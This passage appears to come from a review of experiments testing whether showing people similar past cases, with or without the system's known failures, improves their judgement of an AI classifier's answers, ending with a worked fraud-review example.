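The neighbours all supported the classifier's answer, but people could still use them to spot a mistake. For example, when the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, people could see that the label was wrong because the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. But two breeds of dog can look almost identical to someone who doesn't know them, and neighbours from the wrong breed then make the mistake look convincing.

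The dog result also depends on the mix of photographs. Two thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, and half of the wrong ones were for pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. The researchers also estimated how well people would do on unaltered photographs if the classifier made mistakes at its normal rate. By that estimate, people who saw neighbours would judge 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, compared with 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted labels with high confidence scores. People who saw heatmaps or only the confidence score would do worse than the rule.

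A small test with machine learning researchers had results in the same direction as those for objects and animals. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps 68.0%. The researchers were experts in classifiers rather than in the things photographed, and the test had no group that saw neither explanation.

*Play MNIST For Me!* cites two more favourable studies from 2020. Buçinca and colleagues found that people were better at judging the fat content of meals from photographs when a system explained its predictions with similar dishes. Yang and colleagues asked 33 people to assess a tree-leaf classifier that was right 71% of the time, and found that some ways of displaying examples made people's trust better match whether each answer was correct.

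### Cases that include the system's failures

Showing similar cases worked especially well when people could see that the system had been wrong about some of them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people either to judge from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or to guess someone's profession from a biography. Participants first made 16 decisions alone, then went through the same 16 with an AI system's help while thinking aloud. For half of these, they saw how much each feature or word had counted in the AI's prediction, and for the other half they saw the two most similar people in the training data.

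For each similar person, the screen showed both the system's prediction and the true answer. Participants could see when the system had been wrong about someone very like the person in question and take this as a warning. Six of the system's 16 predictions were wrong.

Feature-based explanations did not help people make better decisions than they made alone, and led them to accept incorrect predictions. When participants were shown similar people instead, they accepted fewer incorrect predictions and did better than either they or the system did alone. Copying the true answer for the nearest person could not have produced this result, because it would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions.

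The recordings suggest this was because participants could read a profile and form their own view before looking at the similar cases, whereas highlighted words drew their attention straight away. One complained that the highlights made them "think less". Participants also used what they knew to decide whether a similar person was comparable, for example by checking that the two had similar working hours and education.

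The study was small, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. It also had no condition in which people saw the system's predictions without an explanation, so it can't separate the benefit of the cases from the benefit of the predictions. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found the opposite: examples did less than feature explanations to help people rely on a system appropriately.

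### Why the results differ

The experiments' main results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in what participants could see on the screen and how often the system was wrong.

| Experiment | Wrong answers | Cases on the screen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Play MNIST For Me!* | 3% to 60% | images similar to the query | people rated mistakes as slightly more correct |
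| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, objects and animals | 67% | nearest images with the chosen label | better judgements than with GradCAM |
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, dog breeds | 67% | nearest images with the chosen label | worse judgements than with no explanation |
| van der Waa and colleagues | 33% | two past successes | more agreement, no clear change in accuracy |
| Chen, Liao and colleagues | 38% | similar people, with the system's successes and failures | fewer wrong predictions accepted than with feature explanations |

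Cases help people who can tell when a comparison fails. Someone who knows what birds look like can reject the lorikeets, but most people can't do the same with unfamiliar dogs or Kannada numerals. A fraud analyst probably falls between these groups, judging comparisons well when the scheme is familiar and poorly when it is new.

Readers who can't judge the comparison depend on the past outcomes they are shown. The insulin experiment showed that an opposing case is not enough if the system was right in that case too. The income and biography screens could show that the system had failed on similar people, and participants who used them became more selective. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would give two groups the same cases and hide the verdicts from one group.

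How often the system is wrong also affects whether cases appear to help. Suppose cases make people more likely to agree with every answer, right or wrong, by $\delta$ percentage points. If a share $r$ of the answers is right, accuracy changes by

$$\delta r-\delta(1-r)=\delta(2r-1)$$

Agreeing with more answers indiscriminately raises accuracy when most answers are right and lowers it when most are wrong, so it can look like a benefit in one experiment and a harm in another. It can't explain why accuracy rose for objects and animals, where most labels were wrong. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that people shown explanations generally accepted more labels. If that was also true of people shown neighbours here, accuracy could have risen only if they had become better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

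In fraud review, most flags may be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are real, and an analyst working without cases would confirm 16 of those and 24 of the 80 false alarms, making 72 correct decisions in total. If seeing cases made the analyst 10 percentage points more likely to confirm any alert, the analyst would catch two more frauds but hold up eight more genuine payments, and correct decisions would fall to 66. Catching the two extra frauds could still be worth the added delays if the frauds were large, so a bank testing a screen that shows cases would need to report its effect on real alerts and false alarms separately.
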